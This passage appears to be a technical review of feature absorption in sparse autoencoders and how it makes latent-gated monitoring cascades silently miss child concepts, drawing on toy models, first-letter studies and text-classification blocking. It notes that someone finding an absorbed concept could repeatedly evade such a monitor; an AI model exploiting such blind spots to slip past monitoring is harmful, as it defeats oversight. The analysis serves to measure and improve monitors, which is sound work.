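These figures amount to gate recalls, although the paper did not build a cascade. The middle row shows the pattern expected from absorption. In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, whose decoder column contained part of the "a" direction. These were the three prefixes that the general latent mostly missed. The table lists no separate latent for "ah" at that width, and the general latent's recall on "ah" stayed at 1.00.

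In the last row, $k$ rose fourfold along with width, so width alone does not explain the recovery. When the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same $k$ as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too strict a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. That agrees with the batch TopK calculation, in which a budget of 2 was slightly too small for an average of 2.14 features.

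This makes a large $k$ at least as promising for an operator as a wide dictionary. But the evidence comes from embeddings of whole texts, and the paper lists activations inside language models as still to be tested. The argument also does not apply directly to SAEs with an L1 penalty. They have no fixed limit on the number of active latents that could be set high enough, and in Chanin and colleagues' proof any positive penalty favours absorption, even when there is a latent available for every feature.

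### When the parent replaces its children

Some researchers use "absorption" for nearly the opposite outcome, in which the general latent remains and the specific ones disappear. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines when an SAE will represent a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, with a single "fruit" direction instead of a separate direction for each.

Their model gives each child the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared parent direction, $r_i$ is the part peculiar to child $i$, and α sets the size of that part. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If $k$ children are present at once, the activation is $k v$ plus α times the sum of their $r_i$. (This $k$ counts concepts in the input and is not the limit in a TopK SAE.) The SAE pays a penalty λ for each active latent, and Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of representing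 the input:

- One latent for each child present gives a perfect reconstruction and costs $\lambda k$.
- A single parent latent costs λ but loses all the peculiar parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$.

The parent alone is the less costly choice when $\lambda + \alpha^2 k \le \lambda k$, which means when λ reaches

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.50 for two children and 0.33 for four. A shared latent saves more when more children appear together. With only one child present, there is no threshold, because a parent latent saves nothing and still adds error. A token such as "short" is one word, so its first letter has only one child at a time and the formula does not apply.

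*HiPACE* distinguishes three senses of the word, and their consequences for a gate differ:

| Sense of "absorption" | What happens | Consequence for a gate on the parent's latent |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped cases, as in Chanin and colleagues | The general latent stays silent where a specific one fires | It misses those children |
| Structural, as in the formula for $\lambda_c$ | One parent latent replaces the children's latents | It fires, but there are no child latents behind it |
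| Firing on a single input | Child latents may exist but do not fire on that input | It can fire, but the child latents behind it stay silent |

Only skipped cases lower the gate's own recall. In the other two kinds of case, a cascade of child latents would detect nothing, but child probes could still work because they do not rely on the dictionary. Zhang and colleagues link skipped cases to the L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues' batch TopK experiment, which had no such penalty, is evidence against this link.

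The evidence for the threshold is strong on synthetic data and mixed on a real model. Predicted and actual crossover points agreed to within 6% in all 30 synthetic settings, but this check compared the costs of the two strategies directly, without any training. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs, the crossover came within one step of the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the peculiar parts.

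For the real model, they used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, and 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They registered in advance the prediction that a family with a higher threshold would be less likely to share one dominant latent, and they required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The correlation was +0.41, opposite to the prediction. They attribute this largely to family size, since one latent is more likely to dominate in most members of a small family by chance. They had also used family size as $k$, which in the theory is the number of children present at the same time.

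Zhang and colleagues then designed another measure, which compares how well the SAE's decoder columns match the family's shared direction and the directions of its members. They chose its exact form for each layer using the first set of families, and froze it before testing new ones. On the new families the correlations were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11, and they did not appear when family members were randomly exchanged. This is decent evidence that decoder columns reflect real families of concepts, but not much evidence about gates, because the measure does not record which latents fire. Adding the parent's direction to the model's activations also shifted its output by exactly the same median amount as adding a child's, so the experiment could not separate the two effects.

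### Whether training reaches these solutions

Most of these arguments concern the solution with the lowest loss, but training may stop somewhere else. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts create partial minima with the absorption pattern, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. In the paper's example, one latent fires only for Border Collies and another for the other three dog breeds. Training might therefore stop at absorption even when a better solution exists, and careful training would not necessarily get the SAE out of it.

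A much larger toy experiment produced neither clean features nor absorption. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) followed a protocol that Lionel Levine had posed as an open problem. It packs 256 features into 64 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. The features form 128 pairs, and a chosen fraction of them are parent and child. A run counts as a recovery if each of the 256 features has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. It counts as a merge if some latent is almost exactly a mixture of two features and has a similarity of at most 0.9 with either one.

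Plascencia trained 200 SAEs in ten settings and found no recoveries and no merges. A further 3,300 SAEs, trained with a faster optimiser across all 165 settings of the protocol, gave the same result, though a third of these had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered 256 features. Nearly all the SAEs in the main experiment reconstructed the activations very well, but their latents matched no feature closely. The typical feature's best match had a similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and 10 to 28 times as many latents were active as the true features would have required. Plascencia calls this the diffuse phase. Training for twice as long in the most favourable 256-latent setting made almost no difference.

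Levine's research agenda proved that the best dictionary for two features has one latent for the parent and one for parent and child combined, which is full absorption. None of Plascencia's SAEs contained such a combined latent, even when every feature belonged to a parent-child pair. So a proof about the best dictionary for two features does not reliably predict what training will produce with hundreds of features.

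The experiment is weaker evidence against absorption itself. Its criterion for a merge excludes mild cases. If the features are perpendicular, a child's latent that has absorbed a share δ of its parent has a similarity of 1/√(1 + δ²) with the child. This falls to 0.9 only when δ reaches about 0.48, so the 95% toy model, with a δ of 0.33, would not have counted as a merge. Plascencia also examined decoder directions rather than checking whether parents' latents failed to fire on their children. The conditions were also hard, with up to eight features active on an average input in only 64 dimensions, and the SAEs were basic L1 SAEs.

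SAEs trained on language models cannot be wholly in the diffuse phase, since many of their latents track recognisable concepts, such as the two for "L" in Gemma Scope. Someone choosing a gate would also notice a diffuse dictionary more easily than absorption, because no single latent would match the parent concept well and k-sparse probing would give a low F1. The absorbed latent in the four-feature model has an F1 of 0.89 and perfect precision, and only measuring recall separately on the child would reveal that it never fires there.

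## How often general latents miss in real language models

Toy models show that absorption can happen, but an operator choosing a gate needs to know how often it happens in dictionaries trained on real language models. Counting the misses requires a parent concept whose cases can all be listed without dispute. Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies of the first letters of words.

### The first-letter task

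Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B, an open model with about two billion parameters, to name the first letter of a token. Each prompt contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the activation at the token "dog", where the model first has to work out the letter. They then trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and ran all their tests on the other 20%.

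In the first-letter task, spelling determines each token's correct label, the hierarchy is exact, and the number of cases is finite. Zhang and colleagues, who used the same task in their geometric study of SAEs, counted 168,964 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space. Their probe identified the first letter with 0.958 accuracy at layer 12. If the probe detects an initial S but the "starts with S" latent does not activate, the information was in the model's activation and the SAE failed to represent it in that latent.

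The task differs from monitoring in two ways. The model has to name the letter, whereas it rarely needs spelling to process ordinary text. Researchers also count each vocabulary token once, however common it is. Common words are more likely to have their own latents, which could absorb the letter, so absorption may affect a larger share of running text than of the vocabulary.

### The word "short"

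The "short" case comes from a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt with several S words, it fired on all of them except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fired on that word instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the figure for the general latent, 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 normally does on S words, so it contributes about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 would have.

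Similarity to a probe doesn't prove that the model uses this part of the latent. Chanin and colleagues therefore tested it by ablation, setting a latent to zero and measuring how the model's output changed. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this measure by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect close to 0.5. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared, so the model had been using the small S component of a latent that people would label "short".

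A cascade gated on latent 6510 would therefore never run a detector for "short", although the language model has the information that the word starts with S. Examples of the latent's strongest firings would not reveal this miss, because they include only words on which it fires.

### Counting absorbed tokens

To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate. They calculate it separately for each letter:

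1. Use k-sparse probing to find the letter's main latents, including any into which the letter has split.
2. Collect the tokens on which all of these latents are silent but the linear probe is correct. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each of the other latents on those tokens.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the second-largest by at least 1.0.
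5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 S tokens, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 pass both thresholds. The absorption rate is 6% because it excludes the other 90 misses, but the gate misses 15% of the tokens.

The cosine threshold is a weak filter, because roughly one random direction in nine would pass it by chance. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, so the cosine similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The ablation test does most of the filtering, and Chanin and colleagues judged that any value from 0.5 to 3.0 would work as well as 1.0 for its threshold.

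They say the rate is probably an underestimate because it leaves out two kinds of cases. In the first, several latents together replace the general latent that fails to fire, so no single ablation effect stands out. In the second, called partial absorption, the general latent still fires weakly. Cases of the first kind are real gate failures, but partial absorption matters only for a gate with a threshold above zero.

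The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. At around layer 18, the model copies the letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it will give its answer. Ablating a latent at the word's position then has almost no effect, even if that latent still carries the letter. Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues in later layers, but their method cannot detect it there.

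### A score without ablation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, replaced ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. It measures how much of the probe's direction each latent writes. Let $M$ be the amount from the letter's main latents and $A$ the amount from all other latents that contribute positively. If the main latents supply less of the direction than the activation contains, the score for that token is

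$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

and otherwise it is zero. The SAE's score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. (The published charts show one minus this average, so that higher is better.)

The toy model's partial absorption readings show how the SAEBench score differs from the absorption rate. When parent and child both had a strength of 1.00, the parent's latent activated at 0.22 and the child's latent supplied the remaining 0.78 of the parent's direction. The SAEBench score for that input would be 0.78. Because the parent's latent was still active, the absorption rate would not count the input, and a gate with a threshold of zero would open.

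A SAEBench score of 0.2 can therefore describe very different gates. The main latents might write 80% of the direction on every token, so the gate always opens. Or they might write all of it on 80% of the tokens and none on the rest, so the gate misses 20% of the concept's tokens. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a second score, full absorption, which is more useful to an operator because it separates these cases. It requires every main latent to be essentially zero and one other latent to supply at least 40% of the probe's direction.

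Small differences in either score may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran six other SAEBench tests on an unchanged SAE with new random seeds. The spread of the scores was between about 0.2% and 39% of their average, depending on the test and its settings. He left out the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific fault, so he did not estimate its noise.

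### Rates by width, sparsity, layer and model

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, and it showed no clear pattern across layers 0 to 17. The absorption rate differed widely between letters, and the worst-affected letters varied from one SAE to another.

They also trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the first eight layers of two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK SAEs on the Llama model. The L1 SAEs had L0s of 25 to 50 for Qwen2 and 27 to 110 for Llama. Absorption appeared in all three groups, so it is not limited to Gemma or to the JumpReLU design of Gemma Scope.

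Karvonen and colleagues confirmed the effects of width and sparsity on their own SAEs, which had 4,000 to 65,000 latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption grew with width in all seven designs, though only slightly in one, and fell as L0 rose. They trained every SAE on the same number of tokens, so part of the width effect could arise because larger dictionaries need more training. Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents showed the same width trend in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. These tests included layer 19 of the 2B model, where the ablation method cannot be used. Results for Pythia-160M followed a different pattern, possibly because that model represents spelling less well.

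Zhang and colleagues give the most specific numbers. They applied a full absorption criterion to 36 of the SAEBench SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Averaged over the 26 letters, the rate was 22% to 32% in TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40. It was at most 2.4% in every TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more, and at most 7.8% in every ReLU SAE. They examined five of the SAEs more closely:

| SAE | L0 | Absorbed tokens, all letters pooled | How often the parent's latent fires when a child's latent does | Precision of the parent's latent |
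|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 65% | 0.58 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 41% | 0.80 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 91% | 0.42 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 99% | 0.16 |
| ReLU, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 65% | 0.56 |

At an L0 of 40, widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents raised absorption tenfold. The pooled figure of 41% for the wider dictionary is well above the average over letters. Pooling gives more weight to letters with many tokens, so absorption must be worse for those letters. This is a problem for a cascade, which saves the most computation when the parent is broad.

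The fourth column approximates the average gate recall in a cascade of latents, but it probably makes the gate look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues count a latent as a child if at least half of its tokens start with the letter. A child can therefore also fire on words that start with other letters, where the parent's latent should not fire.

Raising L0 nearly removes absorption in the TopK SAEs, but it makes the gate less selective. At an L0 of 640, the parent's latent for a typical letter fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters, so it hardly works as a gate. An L0 of 160 looks like a better compromise, because a precision of 0.42 harms a gate less than a recall of 41%. Google recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for its newer open SAEs, which is close to the worst row of the table. However, those SAEs have a different design and are for a different model, so their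 absorption rates could be quite different.

### What fires in place of the general latent

In the parent-and-child account, the latent that fires instead of "starts with S" should represent something that always starts with S. Zhang and colleagues checked this for 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs. They counted an absorbing latent as contained in the parent's latent if at least 70% of the tokens that activate it also activate the parent's latent. None met this threshold.

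This result alone does not count against the parent-and-child account, which also predicts little overlap. In full absorption, the child's latent fires exactly where the parent's latent does not. The stronger evidence against the account is that about half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents did not start with the relevant letter. Many of these latents represented a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause". The first three start with H but the last does not, so the meaning "home" makes an initial H more likely without guaranteeing it.

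In the table's 4,000-latent TopK SAE, for example, the main latent for the letter S, number 3477, has a recall of 0.77 and misses 682 test tokens. Of these, 486 are absorbed, and latent 2108 absorbs 306 of them. That latent fires on the letter sequence "st" anywhere in a token, including in "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. It fires on "stasis" and "STOR", where the S latent does not.

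A recall of 0.77 with 682 misses implies about 2,970 S tokens in the test set, so roughly 16% of them are absorbed. The same SAE's absorption rate across all letters is 4%. An operator who knew only the overall rate would greatly underestimate absorption for this gate.

A single latent rarely accounts for as large a share of the parent's misses as latent 2108 does. A typical absorbing latent accounts for about 1%. In the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to cover half of the absorbed tokens. Adding one or two latents to a gate would therefore usually recover few of the missed tokens.

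These findings qualify the parent-and-child account but do not refute it. Absorption can occur when two concepts overlap, even if neither implies the other, and the SAE uses the more specific one for the cases they share. An operator who checks only the subtopics listed under a parent could therefore miss a blind spot. For example, an operator listing types of S words would probably not include "st anywhere", yet its latent keeps the S gate from firing on hundreds of S words.

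*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also questions how often learned features form true hierarchies. In 99.6% of the 916 links it classed as containment between features, the two features shared fewer than half of their top eight tokens. This is weaker evidence, since "animal" and "dog" could have different top tokens and still be parent and child.

The four-feature toy model does not fully explain the overlaps either. When the child appeared with its parent 95% of the time, the parent's latent weakened but still fired. It should weaken even less when they appear together about 50% of the time. In TopK SAEs, competition between latents is another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a child's latent fired and the parent's did not. At an L0 of 20, the parent latent's score before the cut-off was positive on 85% to 96% of these tokens, compared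 with 2% to 12% for a random latent. On those tokens, the parent's latent did not fire because too many other latents had higher scores.

The parent latent was seldom close to firing on such tokens, though. In SAEs with an L0 of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so raising k slightly on an existing TopK SAE would not make it fire. In ReLU SAEs, competition between latents for a place in the top k cannot be the cause, because a latent is silent only when its pre-activation is zero or negative.

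### Misses that are not absorption

A gate can also miss a token when no other latent has absorbed its feature. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between the SAEs' miss rates and their absorption rates. When they counted only misses where another latent associated with the letter fired, the correlation rose to 0.95.

The gap comes mostly from ReLU SAEs with a low L0. In those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens. These dictionaries had low absorption rates because they had no real latent for the letter to be absorbed, but they would make very poor gates.

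This probably also explains why two studies of SAEBench dictionaries rank the ReLU design differently. Karvonen and colleagues found that it had the worst absorption scores of the seven designs, whereas Zhang and colleagues found much lower rates in ReLU SAEs than in the worst TopK SAEs. The SAEBench score counts any positive contribution from other latents. If a dictionary has no good S latent, many unrelated latents each contribute a little of the S direction, and the score is high. These cases don't count under the stricter criterion, which requires one latent to supply a large share.

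Some misses are partly due to the language model itself. The main latents for B and M often missed Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-" and "me-". Even among verbs that the probe classified correctly, absorption explained only 1 of 84 misses for "ber-" and 6 of 243 for "me-". Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses to the language model weakly encoding the first letter of such words.

For each letter, they also looked at the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens, which is a plausible way to choose a gate. Absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that these latents missed, so a low absorption rate does not guarantee good recall. An operator needs to measure the misses directly, and the absorption rate mainly helps to find their cause.

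### From spelling to meaning

A gate for "cyber attacks" has to detect meaning, so results about first letters may not apply well to it. The pressure towards absorption depends on which features occur together, not on what they mean, so semantic hierarchies should be vulnerable too. But spelling could be an extreme case, because the first letter is probably a minor part of how a model represents the word "short", and a latent for the word can easily include it. "Cyber attack" may be a much larger part of how a model represents phishing. In the toy model, the parent's latent kept firing when the parent was strong relative to the child.

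Direct evidence is scarce. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extended the absorption test from letters to families of concepts, but it used GPT-2, a model from 2019. *HiPACE* covered 50 noun families, but it measured whether a family shares a decoder direction rather than whether a general latent fails to fire on some of the family's members.

In a small semantic test, Zhang and colleagues wrote 16 lists of English words and placed several of them in broader groups, such as weekdays and months under "time". They again represented each concept by the narrowest latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. In 60% of the comparisons between a list and its group, neither latent's set of activating tokens contained the other's. For random subsets of the group, this happened in only 13%. The dictionary therefore did not preserve the semantic hierarchy,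 just as it had not preserved the spelling hierarchy.

The results are more encouraging for a gate with probes behind it, which needs the group's latent to fire on the words in the list. The broader concept's latent fired on at least 70% of the narrower concept's tokens in 78% to 98% of cases, depending on the kind of nesting, which was mostly based on spelling. The other 2% to 22% of narrower concepts had a gate recall below 0.7. These are the closest published figures to gate recalls for a large set of concepts. However, they apply only where the broader concept had a suitable latent, and many of these latents were so broad that they would save little computation.

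*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* tested geography and species as well as word prefixes. In all three hierarchies, recovery was best at every level in dictionaries of 65,000 or 131,000 latents. This seems to contradict the finding that wider dictionaries absorb more, but the methods differed. This study used embeddings of whole texts, allowed more active latents in its largest dictionaries, and scored recovery by F1, which can hide a missed child concept.

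There is even less evidence on current models. The published absorption rates come from Gemma 2, Qwen2, Llama 3.2, GPT-2 and Pythia, all released in 2024 or earlier, and the largest has nine billion parameters. Open SAEs exist for newer models, including Qwen3-1.7B, and the first-letter test would be easy to run on them, but nobody seems to have published results.

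## What a silent parent does to the detectors behind it

An absorption rate describes a dictionary. The operator of a cascade needs a narrower figure, such as how many phishing messages a phishing detector will find from behind a gate for cyber attacks. For each message, the gate has to fire and then the detector has to fire too. For a child concept $c$ behind one gate,

$$R_c = G_c \times D_c$$

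where $R_c$ is the share of the child's occurrences that the cascade finds, $G_c$ is the gate recall for that child, and $D_c$ is the child detector's recall on the occurrences that the gate let through. If the gate fires on 60% of phishing messages and the detector catches 90% of those, the cascade finds 54%.

The product is exact only with that definition of $D_c$. Operators are more likely to measure a detector on all examples of the child, without the gate, which can give a different figure. If a detector has a recall of 0.90 on all phishing messages and sits behind a gate that passes 60% of them, the cascade's recall could be anywhere from 50% to 60%, depending on how many of the blocked messages the detector would have missed anyway. The cascade's recall can never exceed the gate's, so a better child detector can't make up for a bad gate.

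### Random misses and concentrated misses

Each additional gate adds a factor to the product. If each gate has a recall of 0.95 and misses inputs independently of the others, about 0.857 (0.95³) of the occurrences reach the detector through three gates, and 0.774 through five. *Probabilistic Modelling of Progressive Filtering* (Armano, 2016) makes the general point that sorting documents with a cascade requires several correct decisions in a row, and that an error near the top usually can't be undone. Independence is close to the worst case for average recall, since three such gates would pass 95% of the occurrences if they all missed the same ones and 85% if no two missed the same one.

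Absorption can produce the same average much less evenly. Suppose a hierarchy has 1,000 equally common concepts at the bottom, and each of three gates works perfectly except that it never fires for 5% of the concepts that reach it. About 857 concepts then always reach their detectors and the other 143 never do, so the average is still 0.857.

The two cases differ when the same concept recurs. If a user sends ten messages about one concept and the cascade misses messages at random, the chance that it misses all ten is 0.143¹⁰, or about four in a billion. If the concept is one of the 143, the cascade misses all ten. Someone who discovered such a concept by trial and error could keep using it.

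### How a good average hides a lost child

A gate's overall recall is the average of its recall on each kind of case, weighted by how common that kind is. In the four-feature toy model, the child accounts for a fifth of the parent's cases, so the parent's latent can have a gate recall of zero for the child and still have an overall recall of 80%.

When an absorbed child is rarer, the parent's failure to fire on it is harder to notice. Suppose a parent concept is present on 10,000 tokens, and one fully absorbed child accounts for 200 of them. If the parent's latent fires on all the others, its overall recall is 9,800/10,000, or 98%. The gate never lets the child's detector run, even though most people would call that recall excellent. A gate with the same recall that missed tokens at random would pass about 196 of the child's 200 tokens.

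More generally, a gate with an overall recall of $R$ may never fire for a child that accounts for $1-R$ or less of the parent's occurrences. If the parent has 100 equally common children, a gate with 98% recall could miss two of them entirely.

Absorption is much easier to notice when the child is common. In the batch TopK toy model from Chanin and colleagues, the child is present in 60% of the parent's cases, so full absorption would reduce the parent latent's recall to 40%, and nobody would choose it as a gate. Overall recall is therefore least useful for detecting the absorption of rare children, which may matter most in monitoring. Chanin and colleagues single out bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where users need to be confident that a latent tracks the behaviour fully.

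### What the cascade loses in each arrangement

Gating child latents on a parent latent causes the most wasteful loss. In full absorption, the parent latent does not fire because the child latent does, so a cascade that requires both to fire rejects every occurrence of the child feature. In the toy model, the child latent has a recall of 1 without the gate and 0 with it.

In such a case, the gate discarded evidence that was present. On the word "short", for instance, the absorbing latent fired strongly and was visible in the list of active latents. The gate also doesn't save much computation.

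In dictionaries trained on real models, the loss is usually partial. In the worst dictionary that Zhang and colleagues examined closely in their geometric study, a letter's general latent fired 41% of the time that one of its child latents did. A cascade built from those latents would discard more than half of the children's firings, though it would be right to discard those on words that start with other letters.

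Absorption happens inside the SAE and doesn't change the language model's activation, so a phishing probe could still detect phishing there. But if the probe is gated behind a parent latent that stays silent, it doesn't run. This makes the loss harder to discover than when the gated children are latents, whose discarded readings an operator can log and count. Probes that didn't run leave no scores, so the operator would have to store the activations or run the text through the model again.

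A parent probe that gates child probes is not part of a dictionary, so no other latent can fire in its place. It can still miss one child concept far more often than the others, for example if its labelled examples of cyber attacks included hardly any phishing. The recall product also applies to it.

### The threshold decides between a hit and a miss

In partial absorption, the parent's latent still activates, but weakly, so whether an input passes depends on the gate's threshold. In the toy model, the parent's latent had activations of 0.22 and 0.12 on two inputs that contained the child. A gate with a threshold of 0.15 would pass the first and block the second.

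The toy model's settings allow a rough estimate of the effect on recall. The parent's strength varies around 1 with a variance of 0.1. When the parent is alone, the latent's activation is equal to the parent's strength. When the child is also present, the activation is about 0.78 lower, or zero if that would be negative. The gate recalls below are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the strengths follow a bell curve and that the child is present in a fifth of the parent's cases.

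| Gate's threshold | Recall when the parent is alone | Recall when the child is present | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 76% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 65% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 98.7% | 40% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 19% | 79% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.3 lowers the detection rate by about one percentage point when the parent is alone and by 36 points when the child is present. An operator who raised it to get rid of false alarms, and checked the effect only on examples of the parent alone, would see almost no drop.

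Chanin and colleagues considered counting weak activations as absorption too, but concluded that requiring complete silence is the better test of whether a latent can still serve as a classifier. That is right for a classifier that accepts any positive activation. A gate with a threshold of 0.3, however, misses the concept whether the activation is 0.22 or zero.

Lowering the threshold is an old remedy. In *Blocking reduction strategies in hierarchical text classification*, Lim, Sun and colleagues (2004) found that it was one of three methods that let more documents through to the right classifiers. It helps with partial absorption only where the latent's output is still above zero. In the calculation above, the gate still misses 24% of the child's occurrences at a threshold of zero, and no lower setting would recover them because the latent's output is zero on all of them. Lowering the threshold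 also can't recover weak scores that a JumpReLU or TopK SAE has already set to zero.

### The blocking problem in document sorting

Researchers who sort documents into trees of topics have measured the same failure. In *Performance measurement framework for hierarchical text classification*, Lim, Sun and Ng (2003) defined a gate's blocking factor as the share of documents belonging under the gate that it wrongly rejects, which equals one minus its overall recall.

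One experiment used three small trees built from Reuters-21578, a collection of news articles, with yes/no classifiers at every node. The gates at the top of the three trees blocked 10.1%, 4.9% and 15.4% of the articles when the classifiers used naive Bayes, and 4.3%, 4.2% and 10.8% when they used support vector machines, a stronger method.

The tree with the highest blocking had one branch for animal feed and crops and another for metals. An article had to pass the gate at the root and then the gate for its branch before the classifier for its own category could examine it. The published counts for naive Bayes show where the articles went:

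| Category | Test articles | Passed the root gate | Passed both gates | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal and feed | 19 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Barley | 14 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Rice | 18 | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Cocoa | 24 | 23 | 21 | 14 |
| Strategic metals | 11 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Copper | 18 | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| Iron and steel | 14 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Tin | 12 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 130 | 110 | 98 | 66 |

(The original table of blocked articles swaps the labels for tin and for iron and steel, but the number of articles in each shows which is which.)

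The root gate's overall recall was 85% (110/130), which hid a recall of only 29% (4/14) for iron and steel. The recall product for that category is 4/14 × 4/4 × 3/4, or 0.21, which matches the recall that Lim and colleagues published. The category's own classifier found three of the four articles that reached it. All 12 tin articles passed the root gate, but the metals gate then lost seven of them, and the root gate's 85% doesn't show that loss either.

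A better gate, a support vector machine at the root, blocked fewer iron and steel articles than naive Bayes (five of 14 instead of ten) but more articles on strategic metals (five of 11 instead of two). These are small numbers, and some categories had very few training articles. The root of this tree was also an odd concept to learn, since it grouped cocoa with steel.

These gates were ordinary classifiers trained on labelled articles, so none of the misses came from absorption. The gates' errors still fell mainly on a few categories, which gives an operator reason to check every child separately, whatever kind of gate is used. When the gates are SAE latents, absorption is another cause of this clustering.

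*A Route Confidence Evaluation Method for Reliable Hierarchical Text Categorization* explains that blocking arises when a classifier can reject a document for scoring below a threshold. Some document sorters avoid blocking by always passing the document to the highest-scoring branch. A monitor for cyber attacks needs to be able to reject text, because most of what it reads belongs to none of its concepts and a gate that always opened would save no computation.

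Forcing the top level to choose a branch doesn't remove the dependence on it either. *H2EDL* (Liu and Zhuang, 2026) tested several image classifiers on 40 kinds of skin lesion, grouped into four broad classes. Choosing the wrong broad class accounted for 70–74% of all errors at the finest level. Supplying the correct one raised accuracy at that level from about 0.57 to about 0.79. When the methods received the same amount of help from the higher levels, their accuracy differed by at most 0.013. These figures don't estimate what a gated monitor would lose, because choosing the wrong branch is a different error from a closed gate, but they show how little the lower classifiers can matter when the top one is wrong.

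The problem persists with language models. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HCRE*, had a language model classify the relation between two entities by working down a tree of 277 relations, because it did badly when choosing from the whole list. They needed to add a check at every level to keep early errors from spreading.

### The nearest thing to a measured SAE cascade

No published study appears to report gate recall for a cascade whose gates are SAE latents. The closest system is the hierarchical SAE in *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), which is based on the architecture of Muchane and colleagues. It keeps the *k* strongest top-level latents for each input. Each of these has its own small encoder for narrower latents, which can contribute to the reconstruction only while their parent is active. A top-level latent might stand for "apple" and one of its narrower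 latents for "red apple".

This gate is present during training, so it changes how a silent parent affects the loss. In an ordinary SAE, a silent parent doesn't raise the loss as long as the child's latent writes the parent's direction. In the hierarchical SAE, a silent parent also silences its children, so the reconstruction gets worse unless another top-level latent makes up for their missing output.

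Hill and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, one of which, a synthetic set of ingredients and their varieties, had labels for both levels. On that set they report a ROC-AUC of 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. These nearly equal scores can't show that the second level loses almost nothing. They describe a second network, which the researchers trained on labels that the SAE had produced, and they measure ranking without using a threshold. Hill and colleagues also left out every concept whose best match scored 0.7 or less. A variety that a silent parent had hidden completely could be one of those, and then it would not lower the average.

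Measuring gate recall directly would not be difficult. The first-letter task already supplies a parent for every word, so the only new step would be to count how often the parent's latent fires for each word or family of words.

### Children with more than one parent

A child can have several parents. Phishing, for instance, is both a cyber attack and a kind of fraud. Armano treats every route from the top of a hierarchy down to a category as a separate pipeline, so a category with two parents has at least two pipelines. If the phishing detector runs whenever either gate fires, and each gate has a recall of 0.80 for phishing and misses cases independently of the other, the detector runs on 1 − 0.20², or 96%, of phishing cases.

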